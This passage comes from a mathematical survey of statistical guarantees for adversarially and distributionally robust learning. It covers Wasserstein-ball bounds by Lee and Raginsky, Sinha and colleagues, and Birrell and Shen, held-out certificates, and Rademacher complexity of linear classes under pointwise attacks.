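The bound above requires a multiplier fixed in advance, but the best multiplier depends on the trained model and the sample. Lee and Raginsky apply the bound at $\lambda=1,2,3,\dots$ and replace $t$ with $t+\sqrt{\log k}$ at $\lambda=k$. The failure probabilities then add up to at most $2e^{-2t^2}$. Any other $\lambda$ can be rounded up to the next integer, which does not increase the penalised loss and raises the budget term by at most $\rho$. This is their Theorem 1: with probability at least $1-2e^{-2t^2}$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

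$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\le\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{(\lambda+1)\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z_i)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(\lambda+1)}{n}}\Big\}+\frac{24\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{Mt}{\sqrt n}.$$

The same inequality holds with $P$ and $\hat P_n$ exchanged. The expression in brackets, without the added terms, is the dual formula for the empirical robust risk.

The freedom to choose $\lambda$ adds little to the bound through the logarithmic term, which is 0.021 for $\lambda=100$, $M=1$ and $n=10{,}000$. The extra $\rho$ is a bigger problem because it does not shrink with $n$. At order 2, it adds 0.01 when $\varepsilon=0.1$, and it is 10,000 times larger if distance is measured in centimetres instead of metres. Both the failure to shrink and the dependence on units come from the integer grid. With grid spacing $s$, the extra term becomes $s\rho$ and the logarithm becomes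 $\log(\lambda/s+1)$, so both terms vanish as the sample grows if the spacing is $1/\sqrt n$.

Their Theorem 2 bounds the excess risk of the trained model $\hat f$ when no loss in the class has slope above $L$. The slope limits the multiplier. At the optimal $\lambda$, the robust risk equals $\lambda\rho$ plus the mean penalised loss, and the latter is at least the ordinary risk. Thus $\lambda\rho$ is at most the increase in risk that the adversary achieves, which is at most $L\varepsilon$. Dividing by $\rho=\varepsilon^p$ gives

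$$\lambda\le\frac{L}{\varepsilon^{\,p-1}}.$$

It is then enough to cover models and multipliers jointly over this interval. If the sample space has diameter $D$, changing the multiplier by $\Delta$ changes a penalised loss by at most $D^p\Delta$. The entropy integral over both gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\le\frac{48\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\,D^p}{\varepsilon^{\,p-1}\sqrt n}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

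At order 1, the middle term does not depend on the radius. At any higher order, it grows without limit as the radius shrinks. With $L=D=1$, order 2 and a million examples, the term is 0.48 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 4.8 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. This growth is odd, because a smaller radius means a weaker adversary and so brings the problem closer to ordinary learning, which needs no such term.

The growth comes from the proof's joint cover, which accounts for the full length of the multiplier interval. That length may be far greater than $M$, even though two penalised losses between 0 and $M$ differ by at most $M$. Truncating the entropy integral at $M$ reduces the growth to order $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, consistent with the logarithm in Theorem 1.

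Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, remove the dependence on the radius altogether. They observe that large multipliers hardly need covering. With squared distance as the cost, moving an example by $t$ gains at most $Lt-\lambda t^2$, so the penalised loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most $L^2/(4\lambda)$. All multipliers above $L^2/(4u)$ therefore give the same function to within $u$, and a finite grid handles the smaller ones, with neither step depending on the radius.

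To compare the two bounds at order 2, take a class with 100 parameters for which $\log\mathcal N(\mathcal F,u)=100\log(1+1/u)$ up to $u=1$, and suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, with slope at most 1, on a space of diameter 1. The entropy integral of the class is about 11, and Birrell and Shen's way of adding the multipliers increases it by only about 5%. Without the confidence term, their excess-risk bound is about $570/\sqrt n$ at every radius, while Lee and Raginsky's is about $1{,}030/\sqrt n$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $5{,}350/\sqrt n$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$. To fall below 1, the largest possible loss, Birrell and Shen's bound needs 330,000 examples, and Lee and Raginsky's needs 1.1 million at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 29 million at $\varepsilon=0.01$. For these classes the improvement matters most against weak attacks, but both bounds are still far too large to be useful for samples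 of ordinary size.

Birrell and Shen also allow cost functions that earlier guarantees excluded. In some forms of adversarial training, the cost function penalises only the distance an input moves beyond a radius $r$. If the penalty is the $q$-th power of this excess distance, for $q>1$, the multipliers enlarge the covering number by a factor of order $u^{-q}$, about as much as $q$ more parameters would. If the penalty is infinite, the attack reduces to the pointwise attack and the factor disappears.

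The slope condition still excludes models like the brittle one. Another theorem by Lee and Raginsky requires only one well-behaved model in the class. Robust training selects a model whose empirical robust risk is no higher than the well-behaved model's. Since penalised losses are non-negative, the optimal $\lambda\rho$ cannot exceed this risk. The range of multipliers is therefore still finite, but the error term now grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$.

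They also apply the theory to domain adaptation, where a model is trained on labelled data from $P$ but used on a shifted distribution $Q$. If $Q$ lies in the ball, a model's robust risk exceeds its risk on $Q$ by between 0 and $2L\varepsilon$. The trained model's excess risk on $Q$ is therefore at most its robust excess risk plus $2L\varepsilon$. If the shift moves inputs without changing how labels depend on them, the radius can be estimated from unlabelled examples from both distributions. That estimate brings back the curse of dimensionality, because it must allow for the Wasserstein distance between each sample and the distribution it came from. Even if the radius is known exactly, more data does not reduce the $2L\varepsilon$ term, which is 0.2 for a shift of 0.1 and a slope of 1.

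### The certificate for a fixed multiplier

The training method of Sinha and colleagues uses a fixed $\lambda$, so it fits the covering bound without a grid. Their Theorem 3 gives, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\le\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z_i)+e_n(t)$$

for all models and all budgets. In the notation used here, their error term is

$$e_n(t)=\lambda\,b_1\sqrt{\frac Mn}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\mathcal F,Mu)}\,du+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

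where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are unspecified numerical constants. The factor $\lambda$ in front of the integral does not belong there. The covering argument gives the same complexity for every multiplier, and a change in the unit of distance would alter $\lambda$ without altering any loss. The square root of $M$ should be $M$, since doubling every loss must double the error. For the method itself $\lambda$ is the more serious slip, because the inner maximisation is tractable only when the multiplier is large. At $\lambda=36$ the printed complexity term would be 36 times too large.

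Their Corollary 1 has no such factor. For $k$ parameters ranging over a set of diameter $D$, with losses that change by at most $L$ times the change in the parameters, it gives

$$e_n(t)=b_1\sqrt{\frac{k\,(LD+M_0)}{n}}+b_2\,(LD+M_0)\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

where $M_0$ bounds the loss of one reference model. Here too $LD+M_0$ should stand outside the first root, but the rate of $\sqrt{k/n}$ is right.

The theorem is also stated for all multipliers $\lambda$ simultaneously, but its proof establishes concentration only for a single multiplier. Anyone who tunes $\lambda$ on the training data should therefore use Lee and Raginsky's grid or Birrell and Shen's cover.

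By contrast, the claim about all budgets is sound. The budget enters only through $\lambda\rho$, so one training run gives a guarantee that increases linearly with $\rho$. In the regression example with mean squared error 0.25 and $\|\theta\|_*=4$, a multiplier of 36 gives the bound $0.45+36\rho$. This bound is exact only at the achieved budget $\hat\rho$, which here corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.1$, where the bound and the empirical robust risk are both 0.81. The bound is 1.89 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, where the exact value is 1.69, and 0.45 at $\varepsilon=0$, where the exact value is 0.25.

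Is that achieved budget itself a product of overfitting? Theorem 4 of Sinha and colleagues says that it is not, given enough data. Let $T_f(z)$ be the altered example that attains the penalised loss at $z$, and $c$ the transport cost. The theorem bounds

$$\sup_{f}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c\big(T_f(z_i),z_i\big)-\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[c\big(T_f(z),z\big)\big]\right|$$

by a term of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to logarithms. The argument needs the gradient of the loss to change smoothly with both the inputs and the parameters. When $\lambda$ exceeds the smoothness constant $L_z$ in the inputs, the inner problem has a single peak, and its position moves by at most a constant times $1/(\lambda-L_z)$ per unit change in the parameters. A cover of the parameter set then also covers the adversary's moves.

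As $\lambda$ approaches $L_z$ from above, the cover must become finer. With $L_z=1$, lowering $\lambda$ from 2 to 1.1 requires ten times the resolution, which adds about $2.3k$ to the log covering number. Below $L_z$ the theorem gives no guarantee, since a tiny change in the parameters may make the peak jump to a different location. Stronger attacks, which correspond to smaller $\lambda$, are therefore harder to compute, and results about them are harder to extend from the sample to the population.

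### Small attacks and the gradient norm

The entropy-integral bounds do not improve as the adversary weakens, and they never reduce to the usual bound based on Rademacher complexity. An and Gao's result does so for small fixed radii. They bound the sampling error of both parts of the first-order formula, the ordinary risk and the gradient term.

At order 2 the gradient term is $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square of the gradient norm. Suppose every loss has slope at most $L$ and root-mean-square slope at least $\eta$, both on the sample and under $P$. An error of $a$ in the mean squared slope then changes its root by at most about $a/(2\eta)$. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of squared gradient norms. With probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$, the gap between the empirical and population robust risks is at most

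$$2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+M\sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\eta}\Big(2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)+L^2\sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}}\Big)+\text{remainder}.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary generalisation bound. The next term, which accounts for the attack, scales with the radius and depends on how complex the gradient norms are as functions of the input. Two classes with equally complex losses can therefore differ in how well their robustness generalises. At order 1, the attack term depends instead on how closely slopes at the training examples approach the largest slope of the loss.

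This result needs only complexity on the data, yet it is consistent with the example of the models above the segment because it accounts for the smoothness of the loss. A non-negative, differentiable loss that is zero on the segment also has zero gradient there. If its gradient changes by at most $h$ per unit of distance, the loss at height 0.001 is at most $h\times10^{-6}/2$, so a loss of 1 requires $h$ to be at least two million. The remainder allows for such behaviour through a term $h\varepsilon^2$.

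Suppose $M=1$, $L=2$, $\eta=1$, $h=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $t=3$, with Rademacher complexities of 0.02 for the losses and 0.05 for the squared gradient norms. The ordinary terms total 0.052. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attack adds 0.0075 and the remainder adds at least 0.01. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the attack adds 0.0007 and the remainder at least 0.0001. Kinks in the loss enlarge the remainder, as they do in the clean-risk bounds.

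An and Gao argue that their bound is tighter than earlier ones for small radii, because its extra terms shrink with $\varepsilon$. Birrell and Shen object that such a bound does not tend to zero as $n$ grows with the radius fixed. Both are right, and which point matters depends on the radius and the sample size. If the remainder is exactly $h\varepsilon^2$, it overtakes the ordinary terms at 270,000 examples when $\varepsilon=0.1$, but only at 2.7 billion when $\varepsilon=0.01$. The lower bound $\eta$ on the slopes is a more practical obstacle, and it causes the same problem for wide-margin classifiers as in the exact bounds.

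### A certificate for one trained model

Sinha and colleagues concede that their class-wide bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and suggest evaluating the penalised loss on test examples. The resulting bound covers only attacks on that test set, but Hoeffding's inequality extends it to the population.

Set aside $m$ examples before training. Train the model $f$ on the rest and fix $\lambda$ without looking at the held-out examples. For these examples $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$ is now a single fixed function with values between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every budget $\rho=\varepsilon^p$ at once,

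$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\le\lambda\rho+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z_j)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound does not depend on the complexity of the model class, so it is the same for a linear model and a network with a billion weights. For losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the error term is 0.012.

The 0–1 loss shows what has to be computed. If the model misclassifies $(x,y)$, the penalised loss is 1. Otherwise the only worthwhile move is to the nearest misclassified input, at some distance $r(x)$, and

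$$\varphi_{\lambda,f}(x,y)=\max\{0,\,1-\lambda\,r(x)^p\}.$$

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of test images wrong, another 15% lie at distance 0.5 from the nearest misclassified input, and the rest lie at distance 1 or more. At order 2, a multiplier of 4 makes every correctly classified image contribute zero. Against attacks with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the certified error rate is $0.04+0.05+0.012=0.102$. The best attack on the test set itself moves 4% of the mass by 0.5, which raises the error rate to 0.09.

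One can choose a good value of $\lambda$ using the training data, since the held-out examples are independent of that data. Choosing among 100 candidates on the held-out set instead requires replacing $1/\delta$ with $100/\delta$, which raises the error term from 0.012 to 0.019.

The main difficulty is computing the certificate, which requires the true penalised loss or an upper bound on it. As in training, gradient ascent is reliable only for smooth losses and large multipliers. For the 0–1 loss, a proven lower bound on $r(x)$ is enough, because replacing $r(x)$ with a smaller distance can only increase the value of the formula. This also works for ReLU networks, although a weak lower bound makes the certificate loose.

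A held-out certificate shows how robust a particular trained model is. Predicting how many training examples are needed to make the gap between training and test loss small still requires a bound on the whole class of models.

### Reweighting and softened attacks

In their other main result, Birrell and Shen consider an adversary who can change the proportions of the examples as well as the examples themselves. The adversary first reweights $P$ into an intermediate distribution, at a cost given by a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler, and then transports that distribution to $Q$. The two costs share one budget $\rho$. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence the robust risk becomes

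$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

The exponential puts more weight on the examples that the transport attack damages most. This reweighting had improved adversarial training in earlier experiments, but it had no statistical guarantee.

The covering argument still controls $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$, but dividing by $\lambda$ magnifies sampling errors when $\lambda$ is small. Birrell and Shen overcome this problem for classification, provided that every class is common enough. Their theorem bounds the difference between the lowest robust risk on the sample and the lowest robust risk in the population, and a companion result bounds the excess risk of the trained model.

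The probability of failure includes a term $e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}$ for each class $y$, where $p_y$ is the class's frequency and $p_0$ is a number below the smallest frequency. With ten equally common classes, $p_0=0.05$ and 1,000 examples, these terms add up to 0.07. At 10,000 examples they are negligible. Another term weakens the guarantee more. In the Kullback–Leibler case, it multiplies the usual confidence margin by $e^{C}/p_0$, where $C$ is the largest finite transport cost. With $C=1$ and $p_0=0.05$ the factor is 54, which turns a margin of 0.012 at $n=10{,}000$ into 0.67. The guarantee is the first of its kind for these adversaries, but at such sample sizes it is weak even before the complexity terms are added.

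Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, soften the pointwise attack instead. The adversary must stay within $\varepsilon$ of each input and also pays for departing from uniform random noise in that ball. With an entropy penalty of strength $s$, the worst loss near $z$ gives way to

$$s\,\log\mathbb E_{z'}\big[e^{f(z')/s}\big],\qquad z'\text{ uniform within }\varepsilon\text{ of }z.$$

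A smooth average replaces the maximum, as with entropic regularisation at finite orders. This allows stochastic gradient training with convergence guarantees that the original problem lacks. Wang and colleagues show that, with high confidence, the value of the softened training problem is an upper bound on its population version, up to a small residual. They also give specific bounds for linear and network classes. The covering step still works because if two losses differ by at most $u$ everywhere, so do their softened versions.

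However, the softened risk is lower than the true pointwise risk, and the difference can be large in high dimension. Suppose an attack can change each of 784 pixels by at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss is 1 if every pixel changes in one particular direction and 0 otherwise. The loss is then 1 on only a fraction $2^{-784}$ of the ball, and the softened loss is 0.46 even with $s=0.001$. A guarantee for the softened risk carries over to worst-case attacks only when high losses occur on a reasonable share of the ball, or when $s$ is small compared with the reciprocal of the dimension.

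### Central limit theorems for the robust risk

All these results bound the sampling error from above. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, ask for its distribution. They study the lowest robust risk that any classifier can achieve, with no restriction on the class. The classifier outputs a probability for each label, its loss is one minus the probability of the true label, and the adversary pays a transport cost at a fixed rate instead of having a budget. Let $V(P)$ be this optimal risk. Under a uniqueness condition,

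$$\sqrt n\,\big(V(\hat P_n)-\mathbb E[V(\hat P_n)]\big)$$

converges to a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance is that of a function on the examples which solves the dual transport problem. If several functions solve that problem, they can imply different variances, so the theorem needs the solution to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes with continuous distributions on connected regions, unless the optimal attack pairs off all the mass of one class with all the mass of the other.

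The theorem covers costs such as $d^p$ with $p>1$ but not the pointwise attack, for which the optimal risk can jump. In their example, three equally likely classes lie at the points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and an attack may move a point by at most 1 in total over both coordinates. All three classes can meet at the origin, so the optimal risk is two thirds. If the third point moves outwards even slightly, it can no longer meet the others, and the optimal risk drops to one third. A finite transport cost removes this jump because the cost then rises only slightly when a move gets slightly longer.

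The limit describes fluctuations around the *expected sample value*, which may be far from the population value. Suppose 60,000 images are uniform on the 784-dimensional unit cube, and each has the first label with probability 0.6 regardless of its pixels. No classifier can have a population error below 0.4. In the sample, all images lie many units apart. If the penalty for moving an image is the squared distance, the adversary never gains by bringing two images with different labels together, and an unrestricted classifier can fit them all. The sample value is therefore 0 in practically every draw. This is 0.4 below the population value, even though the sample value hardly fluctuates.

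Kim and Kwon bound the excess risk of the classifier trained on the sample by a constant times $W_1(\hat P_n,P)$, which gives a rate of $n^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$. The covering bounds avoid this rate by restricting the class of models, which Kim and Kwon leave unrestricted.

A second limit theorem is centred on the population value, but it requires smoothing both the sample and the population with random noise. The rate is then $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension. The theorem is asymptotic, and in the example it would become accurate only for samples far larger than 60,000, because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel still leaves the noise distributions around different images so far apart that the smoothed sample value stays near 0.

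## Linear classes and the role of weight norm and dimension

A few lines of algebra give the complexity of a class of linear models almost exactly, under both pointwise and Wasserstein attacks. This complexity depends mainly on the norm of the weights.

### How a pointwise attack changes the complexity

Take linear scores $\theta^\top x$ with labels $\pm1$, and an attack that may move each input by at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm. The best move lowers the margin $y\,\theta^\top x$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, whatever the input. The usual classification losses fall as the margin grows, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at the reduced margin $y\,\theta^\top x-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. If the loss also changes no faster than the margin, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most the complexity of these reduced margins:

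$$\tilde{\mathfrak R}_n=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\theta}\big\{\theta^\top u-\varepsilon\,v\,\|\theta\|_*\big\}\Big],\qquad u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iy_ix_i,\qquad v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i.$$

Suppose the class contains all weights up to a given size, and let $\Lambda$ be the largest dual norm among them. The supremum of the sum is at most the sum of the two suprema, the first of which gives the ordinary complexity $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n$. The second is attained at $\theta=0$ when $v$ is positive and at weights of dual norm $\Lambda$ when $v$ is negative. The mean absolute value of $v$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$, and by symmetry the negative values contribute half of it, so the attack adds at most $\varepsilon\Lambda/(2\sqrt n)$ to the complexity.

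A matching lower bound comes from symmetry. Flipping every sign $\sigma_i$, or replacing $\theta$ with $-\theta$, leaves the expectation unchanged, so the expression in braces could equally be $\theta^\top u+\varepsilon v\|\theta\|_*$ or $-\theta^\top u+\varepsilon v\|\theta\|_*$. The average of two suprema is at least the supremum of the average. Averaging the original expression with the first variant cancels the attack and leaves $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n$. Averaging the two variants cancels the data and leaves the attack. Together,

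$$\max\Big\{\hat{\mathfrak R}_n,\ \frac{\varepsilon\Lambda}{2\sqrt{2n}}\Big\}\;\le\;\tilde{\mathfrak R}_n\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}_n+\frac{\varepsilon\Lambda}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, prove upper and lower bounds on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of linear classes for attacks bounded in any $r$-norm. Their upper bound is at most 2.42 times the lower one. Khim and Loh prove the upper bound with the same constant. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, treat attacks bounded in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The term their upper bound adds for the attack is twice as large, and their lower bound contains an unspecified constant.

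Khim and Loh turn the upper half into a risk bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, weights with $\|\theta\|_2\le B$ and inputs of Euclidean length at most $A$, the population risk under attack exceeds the training loss under attack by at most

$$\frac{2BA}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon\Lambda}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. (Their classifiers also have an intercept, which the formula ignores. An intercept of size up to $b$ can add $2b/\sqrt n$.) With $B=0.5$, $A=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first and last terms are 0.10 and 0.04, as without an attack. If the attack may change each of 784 pixels by 0.1, then $\Lambda=14$ and the middle term is only 0.014. But the same attack can lower a margin by 1.4, which is enough to misclassify an example with margin 1. Most of the damage therefore shows up in the training loss, where the attack's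 effect does not shrink with $n$.

With more than two classes, the known bound is much weaker. Yin and colleagues consider $K$ classes with one weight vector each, and a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin over the highest-scoring other class rises from 0 to $\gamma$. The term that the attack adds to their bound is $K^{3/2}$ times as large as in the two-class case. For ten classes, 784 pixels, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=60{,}000$, this term is $0.72\,B/\gamma$, compared with $0.023\,B/\gamma$ for two classes.

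### When the dimension drops out

The dimension enters through $\Lambda$, and only if the norm that limits the weights is a poor match for the norm that limits the attack. Let the attack be limited in the $r$-norm and the weights by $\|\theta\|_s\le B$. The dual norm is then the $r^*$-norm, with $1/r+1/r^*=1$, and Awasthi and colleagues compute

$$\Lambda=B\,\max\big\{d^{\,1-1/r-1/s},\,1\big\}.$$

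If $s\le r^*$, the $r^*$-norm of a vector never exceeds its $s$-norm, and the two agree for a vector with a single non-zero entry, so $\Lambda=B$. If $s>r^*$, Hölder's inequality allows the $r^*$-norm to be larger by a factor of up to $d^{1/r^*-1/s}$, and a vector with equal entries reaches this factor. The dimension thus drops out exactly when $1/r+1/s\ge1$. For $d=784$ the factors are:

| Attack limited in | Sum of absolute weights at most $B$ | Euclidean norm at most $B$ | Largest weight at most $B$ |
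|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate ($r=\infty$) | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| Euclidean norm ($r=2$) | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Sum of coordinates ($r=1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the usual image attack, $r=\infty$, on weights with Euclidean norm at most $B$, the added term in Yin and colleagues' bound is $0.1\times28B/\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx0.011B$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=60{,}000$. Awasthi and colleagues halve this to $0.0057B$ with a sharper constant, and they prove that the adversarial complexity is at least $0.0040B$.

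Awasthi and colleagues recommend regularising with an $s$-norm with $s\le r^*$, which for $r=\infty$ means the sum of absolute weights. This makes the factor 1, but the same $B$ then describes a much smaller class. A classifier that puts equal weight on $k$ pixels has a sum of absolute weights $\sqrt k$ times its Euclidean norm, and its bound grows accordingly. For pixel values up to 1, images of length 10 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the sum of absolute weights gives a smaller upper bound on the adversarial complexity than the Euclidean norm only when $k\le 8$. The advice therefore suits problems where a few features are enough.

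How much the factor of 28 matters depends on the data. For images of length 10, the ordinary complexity is at most $0.041\,B$, so the attack adds at most 14% to this figure. Doubling the number of pixels at similar brightness would multiply both the length of the images and the attack term by $\sqrt2$, so the proportion would stay the same. As features are added, the attack term comes to dominate only if the length of the inputs stays fixed, for example after normalisation. Yin and colleagues cite an example from Schmidt and colleagues in which learning really is harder under attack. To separate two spherical Gaussian clouds, a learner needs a constant number of examples without an attack and a number of order $\sqrt d$ with one.

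### Whether the added term reflects overfitting

Yin and colleagues take the lower bound as evidence that robust generalisation is at least as hard as ordinary generalisation, because Rademacher complexity usually has the same order as the largest gap between population and empirical risk. This inference needs care for the attack term, because adding a constant to a function changes its correlation with random signs but not the gap between its population and empirical risks. The attack lowers every margin of a linear model by the same amount, $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. If every example lies on the same straight-line part of the loss, this adds the same constant to every example's loss, so the gap does not change.

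When the loss has a kink, as the hinge loss does, the attack can change the generalisation gap. Suppose half the population has margin 11 and the other half has margin 0. The attack raises the hinge loss of the second half by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ and, if this is at most 10, leaves the loss of the first half at zero. The second half's share of the sample typically differs from one half by $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the attack changes the gap by about $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*/(2\sqrt n)$, which is the size of the term in the bound. The term is therefore of the right order for some data but too large for others.

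Arguments based on VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, lead to a milder conclusion. As Yin and colleagues note, Cullina and colleagues proved that a pointwise attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. For 784 features and an intercept, it is 785 with or without the attack. Bounds based on VC dimension depend on the number of parameters but not on the size of the weights, so they cannot show the effect of a norm penalty.

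### A Wasserstein attack on the same class

At order 1 and with unbounded inputs, a distributional attack has a simpler effect. For the hinge and logistic losses, the robust risk is the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, whether the ball is centred on the sample or on $P$. The penalty cancels in the difference:

$$R_{\varepsilon,1}(P,f)-R_{\varepsilon,1}(\hat P_n,f)=R(P,f)-R(\hat P_n,f).$$

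The Wasserstein attack raises the training loss but adds nothing to the generalisation gap at any radius. The increase in training loss can be much larger than under a pointwise attack. Khim and Loh show that a pointwise attack raises the average hinge loss by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ times the fraction of training examples whose loss is positive under attack. If $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*=0.4$ and this fraction is 5%, the pointwise increase is at most 0.02, while the Wasserstein penalty is 0.4. They conclude that distributional robustness is a conservative substitute for pointwise robustness when a good robust classifier exists.

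At order 2 the cancellation is incomplete. For squared loss, let $M_P$ and $M_n$ be the mean squared errors on the population and on the sample. By the closed form $(\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$, the gap under attack is

$$(M_P-M_n)\left(1+\frac{2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*}{\sqrt{M_P}+\sqrt{M_n}}\right).$$

The attack multiplies the ordinary generalisation gap. With $M_n=0.25$, $M_P=0.26$ and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*=0.4$, the gap grows from 0.010 to 0.018, a factor of about 1.8. The factor is larger for a model that fits its sample closely, because the model's errors are small compared with the attack.

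### The weight norm as a complexity penalty

The order-1 formula also shows when the training loss is an exact upper bound on the clean population risk. The condition is $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\ge R(P,f)-R(\hat P_n,f)$, so the radius must be at least the sampling error per unit of weight norm. For linear classes we can bound this ratio. By the definition of the dual norm, the Rademacher complexity of all weights with $\|\theta\|_*\le B$ is

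$$B\;\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|,$$

where the norm is the attacker's. For the hinge and logistic losses, the expected value of the largest sampling error in the class is at most twice this. Both the penalty and the error bound are proportional to the weight norm, so one radius can serve small and large weights alike.

With Euclidean distances, inputs of norm 10 and $n=60{,}000$, the expectation argument gives a radius of $2\times10/\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx0.08$. A guarantee must also allow for an unlucky sample and for weights of every size. If we divide the weight norms into ten ranges, each with an upper limit twice the previous one, and apply McDiarmid's inequality in each, a radius of 0.43 is enough for the hinge loss, with 95% confidence, for all weights with norm up to about 100. If the attack is limited by the largest change to any coordinate, the expectation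 argument gives $2\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}\approx0.031$ per pixel, which depends on the dimension $d$ only logarithmically.

Ordinary learning theory fixes a limit $B$ in advance and adds the same error term for every model within it. The penalty $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ charges each model according to its own norm, and training can trade that charge against the fit. This is how norm regularisation does the work of a complexity term. (On bounded inputs the robust risk can be lower than the penalised training loss, and the guarantee then applies to the penalised loss.)

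*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) presents two guarantees for such models. The first uses a ball large enough to contain $P$, so its rate is slow in high dimension. The second restricts the size of the hypotheses and achieves a rate of essentially $n^{-1/2}$ regardless of dimension. The second kind of guarantee still depends on complexity, which enters the calculation above through the radius, as the Rademacher complexity of the weights with unit dual norm.

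The argument relies on the loss being constant when the weights are zero. It fails if the model has an intercept, because the class then contains models that always predict the same label, and moving the inputs cannot change their loss. Regression has the same problem, because at $\theta=0$ the absolute loss is $|y|$, whose average has a sampling error, while the penalty is zero.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues let the adversary change the outputs as well, at a cost of $\kappa$ per unit. For absolute loss the penalty becomes

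$$\varepsilon\,\max\Big\{\|\theta\|_*,\ \frac1\kappa\Big\},$$

which never falls below $\varepsilon/\kappa$ and so leaves room for error in the outputs. It also removes any reward for shrinking the weights below $1/\kappa$. Classical regularisation corresponds to infinite $\kappa$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find this choice counterintuitive, because it presumes that every future output has already occurred in the training data.

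### Explicit constants for squared transport costs

The order-1 result does not carry over to order 2, where the Wasserstein ball is smaller and the robust risk lower. Le and Malick cover this case by working out the constants in their general exact bound when the model is linear. They use squared distance as the cost and assume the data lie in a ball of diameter $D$ around the origin. The general theorem leaves two quantities implicit, the lower limit $\lambda_{\rm low}$ on the multiplier and the critical radius $\rho_{\rm crit}$.

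For least squares, let $\omega\ge1$ be a lower bound on the squared norm of $(\theta,-1)$ over the class. Then $\lambda_{\rm low}\ge\omega/2$ and $\rho_{\rm crit}\ge D^2$. The first bound reflects the curvature of the loss. When $\lambda$ is below the squared norm of $(\theta,-1)$, the squared loss curves upwards along that direction faster than the penalty curves downwards. The adversary then does best by moving every example to the edge of the sample space. This uses far more than a small budget allows, so the optimal multiplier must be higher. With Euclidean distances, we can always take $\omega=1$, because the last entry of the vector is $-1$. The problem at $\theta=0$ therefore does not arise when the adversary can move the outputs.

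The second estimate requires a sample space that extends well beyond the data. If the data have diameter 1, a ball of radius 1.5 is large enough, because every example is then at least distance 1 from the nearest worst point. With $\|\theta\|_2^2\le3$, the largest loss in this space is 9. For an entropy integral of 30 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 9 billion examples.

For logistic regression, let $\omega>0$ be a lower bound on $\|\theta\|^2$ and $\Omega$ its largest value. Le and Malick give

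$$\lambda_{\rm low}\ge\frac{\omega}{8\,(1+e^{D\Omega})}.$$

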